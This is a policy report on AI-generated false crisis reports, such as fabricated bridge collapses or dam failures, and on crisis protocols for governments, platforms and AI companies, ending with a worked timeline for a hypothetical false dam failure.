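Rani and colleagues also tested whether such conversations teach people to judge new claims for themselves. Over a month, 67 participants rated headlines with pictures, some real and some AI-generated, and discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web. They then judged new items alone. Accuracy was 21% higher with the chatbot's help. But by the fourth week, unassisted accuracy was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because people had become worse at spotting fakes.

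The study was small, and each person judged only a few items at a time, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The chatbot was also more reliable than one would be in a crisis, because the researchers had removed the 6 of 55 items that it misjudged before the study. People who are used to such a reliable assistant might be poorly prepared for one that was wrong about an attack.

### Automatic warnings during major incidents

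The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security has proposed that chatbots show a pop-up during major incidents, warning users not to rely on chatbots for fact-checking while events are still unfolding. This would take little effort, and a provider can show the warning before anyone knows whether the report is true. A provider may notice a false crisis event before the authorities do if thousands of people suddenly ask about an explosion in the same place. Such a surge would be enough to justify the warning, even though it would not confirm that an explosion had happened.

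A general warning has two weaknesses. People may learn to ignore it, as they do other pop-ups, or it may make them doubt accurate information about a real attack. It would also sit oddly above an answer that confidently calls a video fake. The reply itself should change, and it can follow the pattern of a holding statement:

> Posts reporting an explosion at Harbour Bridge began about 15 minutes ago. A search at 14:10 found no confirmation or denial from the police, the fire service or the bridge's operator. The pictures have not been verified. Follow any official alert, and check the fire service's website for updates.

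When an AI model searches for a reported crisis and can't confirm it, its reply should give the time of the search and not present the lack of confirmation as a denial. If an official source has already told people to leave, the reply should start with that instruction.

No experiment has yet tested either the pop-up or a reply like this during an emergency. Providers could run one, comparing how many users in each group open the official page and how many repeat the rumour as fact. In the meantime, changing the reply looks safer because it gives users who are in doubt a next step and still lets the chatbot pass on a confirmed warning at once.

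## Coordination: who decides, who acts and under what limits

In the first hour of a false crisis event, the operator of the bridge or plant in question usually has the facts, the platform controls the posts, and an AI company may know that its tool made the file. None can give the others orders. A crisis protocol is an agreed procedure that sets out who acts when an emergency begins, what triggers their action and what powers they have.

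### What a protocol has to settle

| What the protocol sets | What happened when this was missing or unclear |
|---|---|
| The trigger that starts the procedure | Hawaii's staff knew by 8:10 that the missile alert was false, but did not meet about a second message until 8:27 |
| The lead body, which combines the evidence and decides | Outside partners did not know which part of the US Department of Homeland Security led its work on disinformation |
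| The evidence each party shares | AFP had debunked the Haifa video, but Meta's fact-checkers never reached the copy on Facebook |
| The powers each party has | Hawaii's officials spent time working out whether they needed federal approval for a correction |
| The record they keep | Social media users who sued the US government could not show which removals officials had caused |
| The end point | An altered protest video stayed less visible on Facebook while it waited for a review that never came |

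The Homeland Security example comes from a 2022 inspector general's review cited in *AI-Accelerated Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios*, a July 2026 policy memo by Oh, Kolla and colleagues.

A protocol works better with one trigger for consulting other organisations and a stricter one for using powers. Suppose a fire service opens a 15-minute call with three other organisations whenever an alarming local report starts to spread. Each call takes one hour of combined staff time. If the service opens 300 calls a year and 299 prove unnecessary, they take about two months of one employee's time in all. That is reasonable for catching the remaining case early, but restricting posts 299 times without need would be much harder to justify.

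### Taiwan, Canada and Singapore

Existing designs differ most in who decides and what they can make others do.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Main power | Public record | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's rapid-rebuttal rule | A false claim about a ministry's work | The ministry | Publishing a rebuttal | The rebuttal | None set |
| Canada's election panel | A threat to a free and fair election | Five senior civil servants | Telling the public | A review after each election | End of the election period |
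| Singapore's correction orders | A false statement of fact, if an order is in the public interest | Any minister | Ordering a correction notice or blocking access | Each order | When the order expires or a minister or court lifts it |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 36 | A serious threat to public security or health | The European Commission, on national regulators' recommendation | Requiring the largest platforms to act | The decision and later reports | Three months, with an extension of up to three more |
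| EU Digital Services Act, Article 48 | Extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or health | The Commission and platforms, by agreement | Voluntary commitments | Left to each protocol | Left to each protocol |
| Ofcom's measures in the UK | A serious threat to public safety linked to a surge in certain harmful content | Each platform | The platform's own measures | An internal review that Ofcom can request | After 90 days at most |
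| China's rumour penalties | Spreading a false disaster report | Police and courts | Fines and detention | Some police notices | The end of the penalty |

Taiwan's ministries correct false claims under what officials call the "2-2-2" rule. Accounts of the rule give deadlines from 20 minutes to two hours, but all describe a correction of about 200 characters with two pictures, which people can read and forward in a chat app. The rule mainly shortens the time spent authorising and publishing a correction, which took up most of the delay in correcting Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018.

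In February 2020, a rumour that mask factories were using up the raw material for toilet paper set off panic buying in Taiwan. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, responded with a cartoon of himself from behind, a joke that everyone has only one bottom, and an explanation that the two products use different materials. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, credited the cartoon with ending the rush within days. But shops were also restocking, and panic buying tends to end once people have stocked up, so the cartoon's effect can't be determined from this case. A fixed deadline for responding can lead a ministry to deny a report before checking it, so the deadline should only require the ministry to say something, which may be a holding statement.

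In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants decides whether to warn the public during an election campaign that interference threatens a free and fair vote. The panel made no announcement in the 2019 or 2021 elections, which could have meant either that there was no interference or that it fell below the threshold. During the 2025 campaign, officials also held regular briefings. In one, they described a foreign information operation about Mark Carney on the Chinese app WeChat, although the panel had not found that the election was under threat. Agencies dealing with false crisis events need a similar way to share less serious findings, because most such events never threaten a whole country.

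In Singapore, a minister can order a person or platform to put a correction notice beside a false statement. The statement usually stays up, so the notice reaches people who see it, which a separate official denial often doesn't. In January 2020, the health minister used this power to correct a forum post claiming that a man in Singapore had died of the new coronavirus, when nobody there had. But the minister also decides what is false, and someone who disagrees has to comply first and ask the same minister to reconsider before going to court. This is a practical concern because the first orders, in late 2019, were about posts by opposition politicians and critics of the government.

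### The EU's two procedures

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, contains a compulsory crisis procedure and a voluntary one. The compulsory procedure is in Article 36, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, recommends action. The Commission can then require the largest platforms and search engines to assess how far they contribute to the threat, limit that contribution and report back. The companies choose the specific measures, but the Commission can make them review their choice.

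An early draft of the Digital Services Act let the European Commission declare a crisis alone, with no time limit. In April 2022, 38 civil society organisations objected to both points. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach*, the final law partly addresses both objections, but its definition of a crisis is still vague and can include even a threat.

Article 36 could suit a war or a pandemic, but it is too slow for an invented bridge collapse. The rumour would usually be over before regulators voted, the Commission issued a decision and platforms chose their measures. No published decision under Article 36 is known, so there are no results to judge.

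Under Article 48, the Commission can draw up voluntary protocols with platforms. Platforms may commit to displaying official information prominently, naming a contact for crises or moving staff to urgent work. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, an older voluntary arrangement, the EU Crisis Protocol, covers online crises that follow a terrorist or violent extremist act. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* records that on 12 November 2025 the Commission presented plans for a broader protocol. A year later, the regulators were still discussing its development, according to the European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2026).

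An agreement to share information does not ensure that anyone uses it. Quaritsch writes in *The European Democracy Shield* (2025) that observers consider the EU's existing Rapid Alert System, through which governments share warnings about disinformation, rather unsuccessful. She doubts that a planned European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which would also depend on voluntary cooperation, will do much better. Germany's approach to elections looks more promising for emergencies. According to Democracy Reporting International, the German regulator ran stress tests with the organisations involved and set up channels for reporting incidents. Rehearsals can reveal problems that a written agreement would not, such as a platform's emergency contact who doesn't answer at night.

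### China's penalties

Chinese police can detain people for up to ten days for spreading rumours or falsely reporting a disaster. In serious cases, courts can imprison them for up to seven years. These powers also cover fake disasters generated with AI, as the detention over the invented bridge collapse in Chongqing showed.

Detention comes too late to correct the rumour that prompted it. It could deter other forgers, but announced arrests don't show whether it does, because nobody knows how many people decided against posting a fake. Local witnesses with genuine footage of a collapse have more to fear from detention than forgers abroad, who have little, and may wait for officials to confirm the event before posting. If many witnesses wait, the authorities lose some of the independent reports they need to find out what happened.

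### Britain and the CETaS study

On 11 February 2026, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published a study of AI in the aftermath of crises. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that the researchers reviewed existing work, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident. They found at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a role, including the murders in Southport, England, in July 2024 and the Bondi Beach attack in Australia in December 2025.

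The cases differ widely. After the Southport murders, people used AI to make songs urging listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. The Independent reports that Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the suspect, had been set up through a service that sells AI-generated content as a way to earn passive income. After the Bondi attack, a network of pro-Kremlin sites shared a deepfake that appeared to show a survivor faking his injuries. Stockwell, a CETaS researcher, writes that it drew more than ten million views. After a car drove into a crowd at Liverpool FC's 2025 victory parade, inauthentic accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker.

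The number 15 shows that the problem recurs, but not how often AI affects a crisis or how much harm it adds. The researchers looked for crises in which AI had played a part, so they can't say how many passed without it. The examples above all involve fabricated evidence or misleading claims about real crises. A protocol that starts when police declare a major incident would have covered Southport and Bondi, but it would not start for an invented explosion, because there would be no incident to declare.

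CETaS recommended that the government:

- write a response plan for AI information threats in a crisis
- set indicators and severity thresholds for stepping up the response
- arrange in advance how AI companies will share data with it
- give schools, universities and the public advice on checking facts.

It also asked the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, to set up channels for sharing threat intelligence, and asked the regulator Ofcom to examine how advertising rewards AI-made falsehoods.

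A separate exercise, run by CETaS and the think tank Demos in September 2025, came closer to a false crisis event. It asked 30 experts to work through four imagined crises. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes one in which hostile states spread false claims about British banks, then reveal some small but real thefts as evidence of a cover-up. Customers rush to withdraw their money, banking apps fail under the load, and the failures seem to confirm the rumour. A partial precedent occurred in 2019, when false WhatsApp rumours about Metro Bank, which was solvent, led some customers to withdraw money. The exercise cannot establish how likely a larger run is, but it shows why the lead body may have to differ from case to case, since a fire service can inspect a bridge but only the bank, its regulator and the Treasury can answer a question about deposits.

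#### What the government did next

The government does not seem to have answered CETaS point by point, but it and Ofcom have since taken related steps. In June 2026 Ofcom decided that certain online services should prepare crisis protocols. Under Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), these services should choose and monitor warning signs, and deploy a team that includes senior staff as soon as a crisis is likely. Large services should also open a direct line for the police. After the crisis, or after 90 days if it lasts longer, each service should review its response and record its key decisions, but it need not publish the review. The measures needed to go through Parliament before taking effect.

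Many false crisis events would fall outside these measures, which apply only to surges in particular kinds of illegal content, such as terrorism, hate, threats and foreign interference, or in certain content harmful to children. Several groups asked Ofcom to include misinformation more generally, but it replied that the law did not allow this where the content was neither illegal nor harmful to children. A realistic video of a collapsing bridge may contain no hate, threats or gore. It might count as foreign interference if another state had made it, but nobody is likely to know who made it in the first hour.

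The government announced a review of the crisis powers in the Online Safety Act, but responsibility within Whitehall remained divided. An expert quoted in RUSI's *AI and the UK response to the threat of online disinformation* (2026) counted seven departments involved in the response. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then abolished the one that led on disinformation policy, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 22 September 2026 he announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre could bring the scattered work together, but that Burnham gave few details.

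A centre focused on hostile states would have had no clear role in Lancaster, where nobody has identified who made the bridge picture. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, proposes a broader national framework in PoliticsHome's *The government must protect our democracy from serious information incidents*. The framework would have severity thresholds and set communication procedures, and a new Information Resilience Unit would oversee it. Full Fact's polling suggests that public trust in the unit's own statements would be limited, since in a national emergency 17% of people would not put their greatest trust in any of the institutions the survey named.

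### The United States after the 2025 cuts

In February 2025 the US Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda. The federal cybersecurity agency also cut back its work on election misinformation.

These offices mostly traced foreign campaigns and warned other agencies about them. The Arlington fire department could still refute another picture of the Pentagon on fire without their help. Losing these offices would matter more in a case like the Louisiana chemical hoax, where connecting the text messages, false websites and bots took expertise that a parish emergency office doesn't have. No study has measured how the cuts affected responses to false crisis events.

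Oh and colleagues, eight undergraduates at the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggest how the federal government could rebuild some of this capacity without policing speech. Their memo makes three proposals:

1. The Department of Homeland Security would list the false reports most likely to disrupt each of 16 critical sectors, such as a false dam-failure warning during a flood, and update the list every year. Each emergency plan would name a body responsible for corrections.
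2. Emergency agencies would cryptographically sign their messages, and platforms would mark them as official and show them prominently in the affected area. Only emergency and public health agencies could sign, not elected officials. The arrangement would start with a formally declared emergency, end with it, and lead to a public report.
3. Federal grants would give local emergency managers tools that look for sudden, coordinated surges of posts, instead of trying to judge whether each file is fake.

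The yearly list is the easiest to justify because it costs little and restricts nobody. The third proposal fits the evidence that detectors performed poorly on crisis videos. However, a surge of posts can also mean that a dam really has failed.

The declared-emergency trigger in the second proposal prevents officials from inventing a crisis to gain airtime, but it also excludes most false crisis events, because officials don't declare an emergency over something that hasn't happened, such as a fabricated bridge collapse. Even during a real flood, a declaration might come days after a false video. Signed messages would be more useful if agencies used them every day, so that people already recognised the mark. The memo also proposes that Congress require platforms to take part if they refuse, yet elsewhere describes its proposals as voluntary. It describes such a requirement as content-neutral,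 but courts might disagree, because the law would favour messages from one kind of speaker.

The memo's evidence of harm is uneven. Its deadliest example is the false claim that methanol cures COVID-19, which was linked to about 800 deaths and 5,876 hospital admissions worldwide. This shows how dangerous a false health claim can be, but the claim spread early in the pandemic, before generative AI was widely available.

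### The case for a government lead

Most of these designs give the state a leading role. The argument for doing so can be set out in five steps:

1. Some false reports cause harm within minutes, before ordinary corrections reach people.
2. Limiting the harm requires facts and channels that belong to different organisations.
3. Those organisations respond faster if one body combines the evidence and decides.
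4. A public authority is best placed to be that body, because it runs or oversees the emergency services and answers to voters.
5. The lead body needs power over what platforms show.

There is good evidence that false crisis reports can cause harm within minutes, but only in some cases. The dam rumour of 1955 emptied much of Port Jervis, and the Lancaster picture stopped trains. But the markets had recovered from the Pentagon rumour before any official spoke, so a government lead would have changed little there. Some responses also need only one organisation. Network Rail could stop its trains, inspect its bridge and reopen the line by itself.

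A lead body saves time only if others don't have to wait for it. WestJet could answer a hijacking rumour quickly because its staff were free to post. The denial would have come later if a ministry had needed to approve it. A lead body should collect facts and settle disagreements, while the railway or fire service remains free to publish what its staff have seen.

#### Governments as a source of error

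Public authorities have facts that others lack, but they also make mistakes. Hawaii's emergency agency issued the false missile alert, and a spokesperson in Hubei mistakenly confirmed the rumour that COVID-19 was SARS. Authorities can also have something to hide, as Iran's government did when it denied shooting down flight 752.

The most serious objection to letting authorities suppress unconfirmed reports of an emergency is that some of those reports are true. At the end of December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about patients with what he called SARS. On 3 January the police reprimanded him for making false statements. He was wrong about the exact virus but right that a dangerous infection was spreading. Investigators later found the reprimand improper, and the police withdrew it after Li had died of COVID-19. His message would have been an obvious target under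 a rule against unconfirmed reports, because officials had not yet confirmed what he was describing.

Early reports of a leak or an outbreak are the hardest for a government to judge well, because the first person to notice has no official confirmation and the responsible agency may look bad if the report is true. Countries with independent courts and newspapers can expose an abuse sooner, but usually not within the hour when a warning would be useful.

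#### The French coup video

In December 2025, a fake news video on Facebook reported a coup in France and drew millions of views. President Emmanuel Macron said that an African head of state had written to ask him what was happening. France asked Meta to remove the video, and Macron said the company declined because the video did not break its rules.

The case supports giving governments some influence over platforms. Almost anyone in Paris could see that there had been no coup, so Meta had little reason to doubt the French government's version of events. Meta would have been justified in prominently labeling the video "false" even if it did not meet the company's test for removal.

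The French case is a poor argument for a general power to order removals. In a real coup, the people who have just seized power may control the government's account and want videos of the takeover removed, so a platform can't safely obey every order sent from that account. The law could instead require platforms to answer urgent official requests within an hour and to give their reasons publicly. Under that rule, Meta would have had to explain why it would not even label a video that anyone in Paris could refute.

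#### Murthy v. Missouri

In American law, it can be hard to tell a government request from an order. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused particular restrictions and would do so again.

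The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, it had unanimously held that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not coerce it into punishing speech on their behalf. A fire chief who tells a platform that a bridge is still standing is well within that limit, but a minister who also mentions that the platform's tax treatment is under review may be coercing it.

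The Missouri dispute ended in a settlement, according to the Justice Department announcement that Oh and colleagues cite, though they describe it as ending in March 2026 with a ruling against even indirect pressure. A settlement binds those who agree to it but sets no precedent for other courts, so a local emergency manager who wants to call a platform still can't be sure where the legal limit lies.

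### Four limits on a government lead

Governments can reduce the risk of abuse while keeping most of the benefits of coordination by publishing their requests to platforms, limiting how long measures last, separating fact-finding from content removal, and allowing quick appeals.

Publishing requests would help with the problem in *Murthy*. If a log showed that an official had reported a post at 14:10 and the platform had removed it at 14:25, users and courts would have a record to examine. Singapore publishes its orders and Article 36 requires the Commission to publish its decisions, but Ofcom's measures leave the platform's review private. Some requests contain personal or security details, so the log may have to appear a day later with those details removed. It would also omit anything officials said in unrecorded phone calls.

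Time limits matter most for measures that hide posts. A limit of about three months stops emergency measures from becoming permanent, but it is far too long if a flood warning is restricted by mistake. Even the proposed limit of an hour or two on platform restrictions could be too long for people in the flood's path, which is a reason not to remove unverified warnings at all.

Separating fact-finding from removal best answers the objection that officials have an interest in suppressing true reports that embarrass them. If posts claim that a bridge has collapsed, for example, engineers report whether it is standing, and the platform decides what to do with the posts under rules it has already published. Officials then cannot remove the posts themselves. The separation can fail if a government privately threatens the platform, or if the platform adopts the official finding without checking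 it. It works better when the engineers publish their evidence, because journalists can then test it too.

An appeal has to be fast, and someone other than the original decision-maker should hear it. ISD's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) proposes letting civil society groups flag wrongful removals directly to platforms during a crisis. These groups may notice that a platform has hidden genuine warnings in a minority language its staff can't read. But they would need to be available at night, and few can afford that.

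No study has compared crisis responses with and without these four limits. The reasons for them come from law and past abuses, and the limits could slow a good response. Publishing a log the next day should take almost no time during the emergency itself, but getting a court's approval before every restriction could take longer than the rumour lasts.

### A false dam failure, from minute 0 to hour 24

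Suppose it has rained for three days above the invented town of Eastbrook, which lies 12 kilometres downstream of Hollin Dam. One evening, a fake local news page posts an AI-generated video of the dam bursting.

Few existing designs would allow a response in time, so in this example Eastbrook has its own protocol, under which the fire service leads the response.

How long the fire service can spend checking depends on the water. If a flood wave moves at 4 metres per second, it reaches the town in 50 minutes. If clearing the lowest streets takes 35 minutes, then:

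latest time to decide = 50 − 35 = 15 minutes after the dam fails

A flood wave would take just over eight minutes to reach a river gauge two kilometres below the dam, so a normal reading ten minutes after the video appeared is strong evidence that the dam had not burst when the video was posted.

| Time | Who does what | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | The false news page posts the video | Supported: earlier hoaxes used similar pages |
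| Minute 4 | A resident calls the emergency number. The dispatcher rings the dam's control room on a number from the emergency plan | Supported by cases, including the Louisiana hoax |
| Minute 6 | The dam's operator checks its camera and the water level. The fire service sends one crew to the dam and another to the lowest streets | Supported by cases, including the checks in Lancaster and Queensland |
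| Minute 7 | The fire service opens a call with the operator, the police, the river agency and the platform | Untested for an invented event |
| Minute 8 | The fire service posts a holding statement telling people in the lowest streets to be ready to leave | Untested in an emergency, though experiments support admitting uncertainty |
| Minute 10 | The river agency reports a normal gauge reading. The fire service decides not to evacuate | Untested as a decision rule |
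| Minute 12 | The operator and the fire service each post that the dam has not failed, with a link to the camera | Supported: official denials preceded the decline of rumours in Sydney and about WestJet |
| Minute 14 | The platform asks users to pause before sharing, stops recommending the video and labels it false | Untested as a combination in a real emergency, though simulations support combining measures |
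| Minute 16 | The AI company looks for its watermark and the time of creation. Its chatbot starts quoting the denial | Untested |
| Minute 20 | The fire service sends a phone alert only to the area below the dam, where people are already leaving. Police keep the roads moving | Supported in part: Hawaii shows the value of a wide channel, but Los Angeles shows that targeting can fail |
| Hour 1 | A second video appears, with a claim that officials are hiding the disaster. A local reporter films the dam with an independent engineer | Supported by survey experiments on vivid evidence and independent speakers |
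| Hour 3 | Engineers finish their inspection and the operator says that the dam is sound. The platform's restrictions lapse | Untested |
| Hour 5 | A resident appeals because the platform hid her genuine video of a flooded road. A reviewer restores it | Untested |
| Hour 12 | The fire service repeats the correction for people who slept through it | Supported: the effect of a single correction fades |
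| Hour 24 | The fire service publishes a log of its decisions, its requests to the platform and its mistakes | Untested |

The wording at minute 12 needs care because a camera can show that the dam is standing but not that it is structurally sound. If the operator said the dam was safe before the inspection and engineers then found a leak, people might not believe the evacuation order that followed.

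The denial does not have to wait for the AI company's answer, which the fire service can add to a later update.

The decision is hardest if the camera has failed, the gauge has stopped reporting and nobody in the control room answers. By minute 15 the fire service would know little more than it did at the start, and a storm that could break a dam could also cut off its power and telephones. The fire service should then begin moving people out of the lowest streets and tell them that the failure is unconfirmed. If the video proves false, several hundred people will have spent part of a wet night in a school hall. A town can make an unnecessary evacuation less likely by giving the gauge a backup battery and the dam's operator a satellite phone, both of which would also be useful if the dam did begin to fail.
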